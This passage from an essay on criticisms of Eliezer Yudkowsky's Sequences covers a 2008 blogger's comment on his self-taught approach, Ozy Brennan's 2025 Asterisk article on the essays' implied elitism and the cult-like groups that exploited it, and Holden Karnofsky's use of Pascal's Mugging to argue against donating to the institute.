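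nameandnature noticed part of the problem in 2008. Because Yudkowsky had taught himself, the blogger wrote, he needed clever commenters to tell him when he was covering old ground or had missed the standard arguments against his position. Readers who saw only the essay would miss those corrections.

Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, took the criticism further in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan argued that the Sequences implicitly promise that people can learn a better way of thinking and so join a small elite that will shape humanity's future. Some readers arrived hoping for this, and small groups with domineering leaders offered it. Brennan was writing about groups that had gone badly wrong, so the article doesn't show how most readers fared. It suggests why confidence in a teacher could be dangerous in a community that prided itself on independent thought.

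Karnofsky used the essays' methods against their conclusions, which weakens the critics' case. He cited Pascal's Mugging to explain why a tiny chance of success was no reason to give the institute money. But he had spent years judging charities and brought his own standards to the essays, and a 20-year-old student was much less likely to have such standards.
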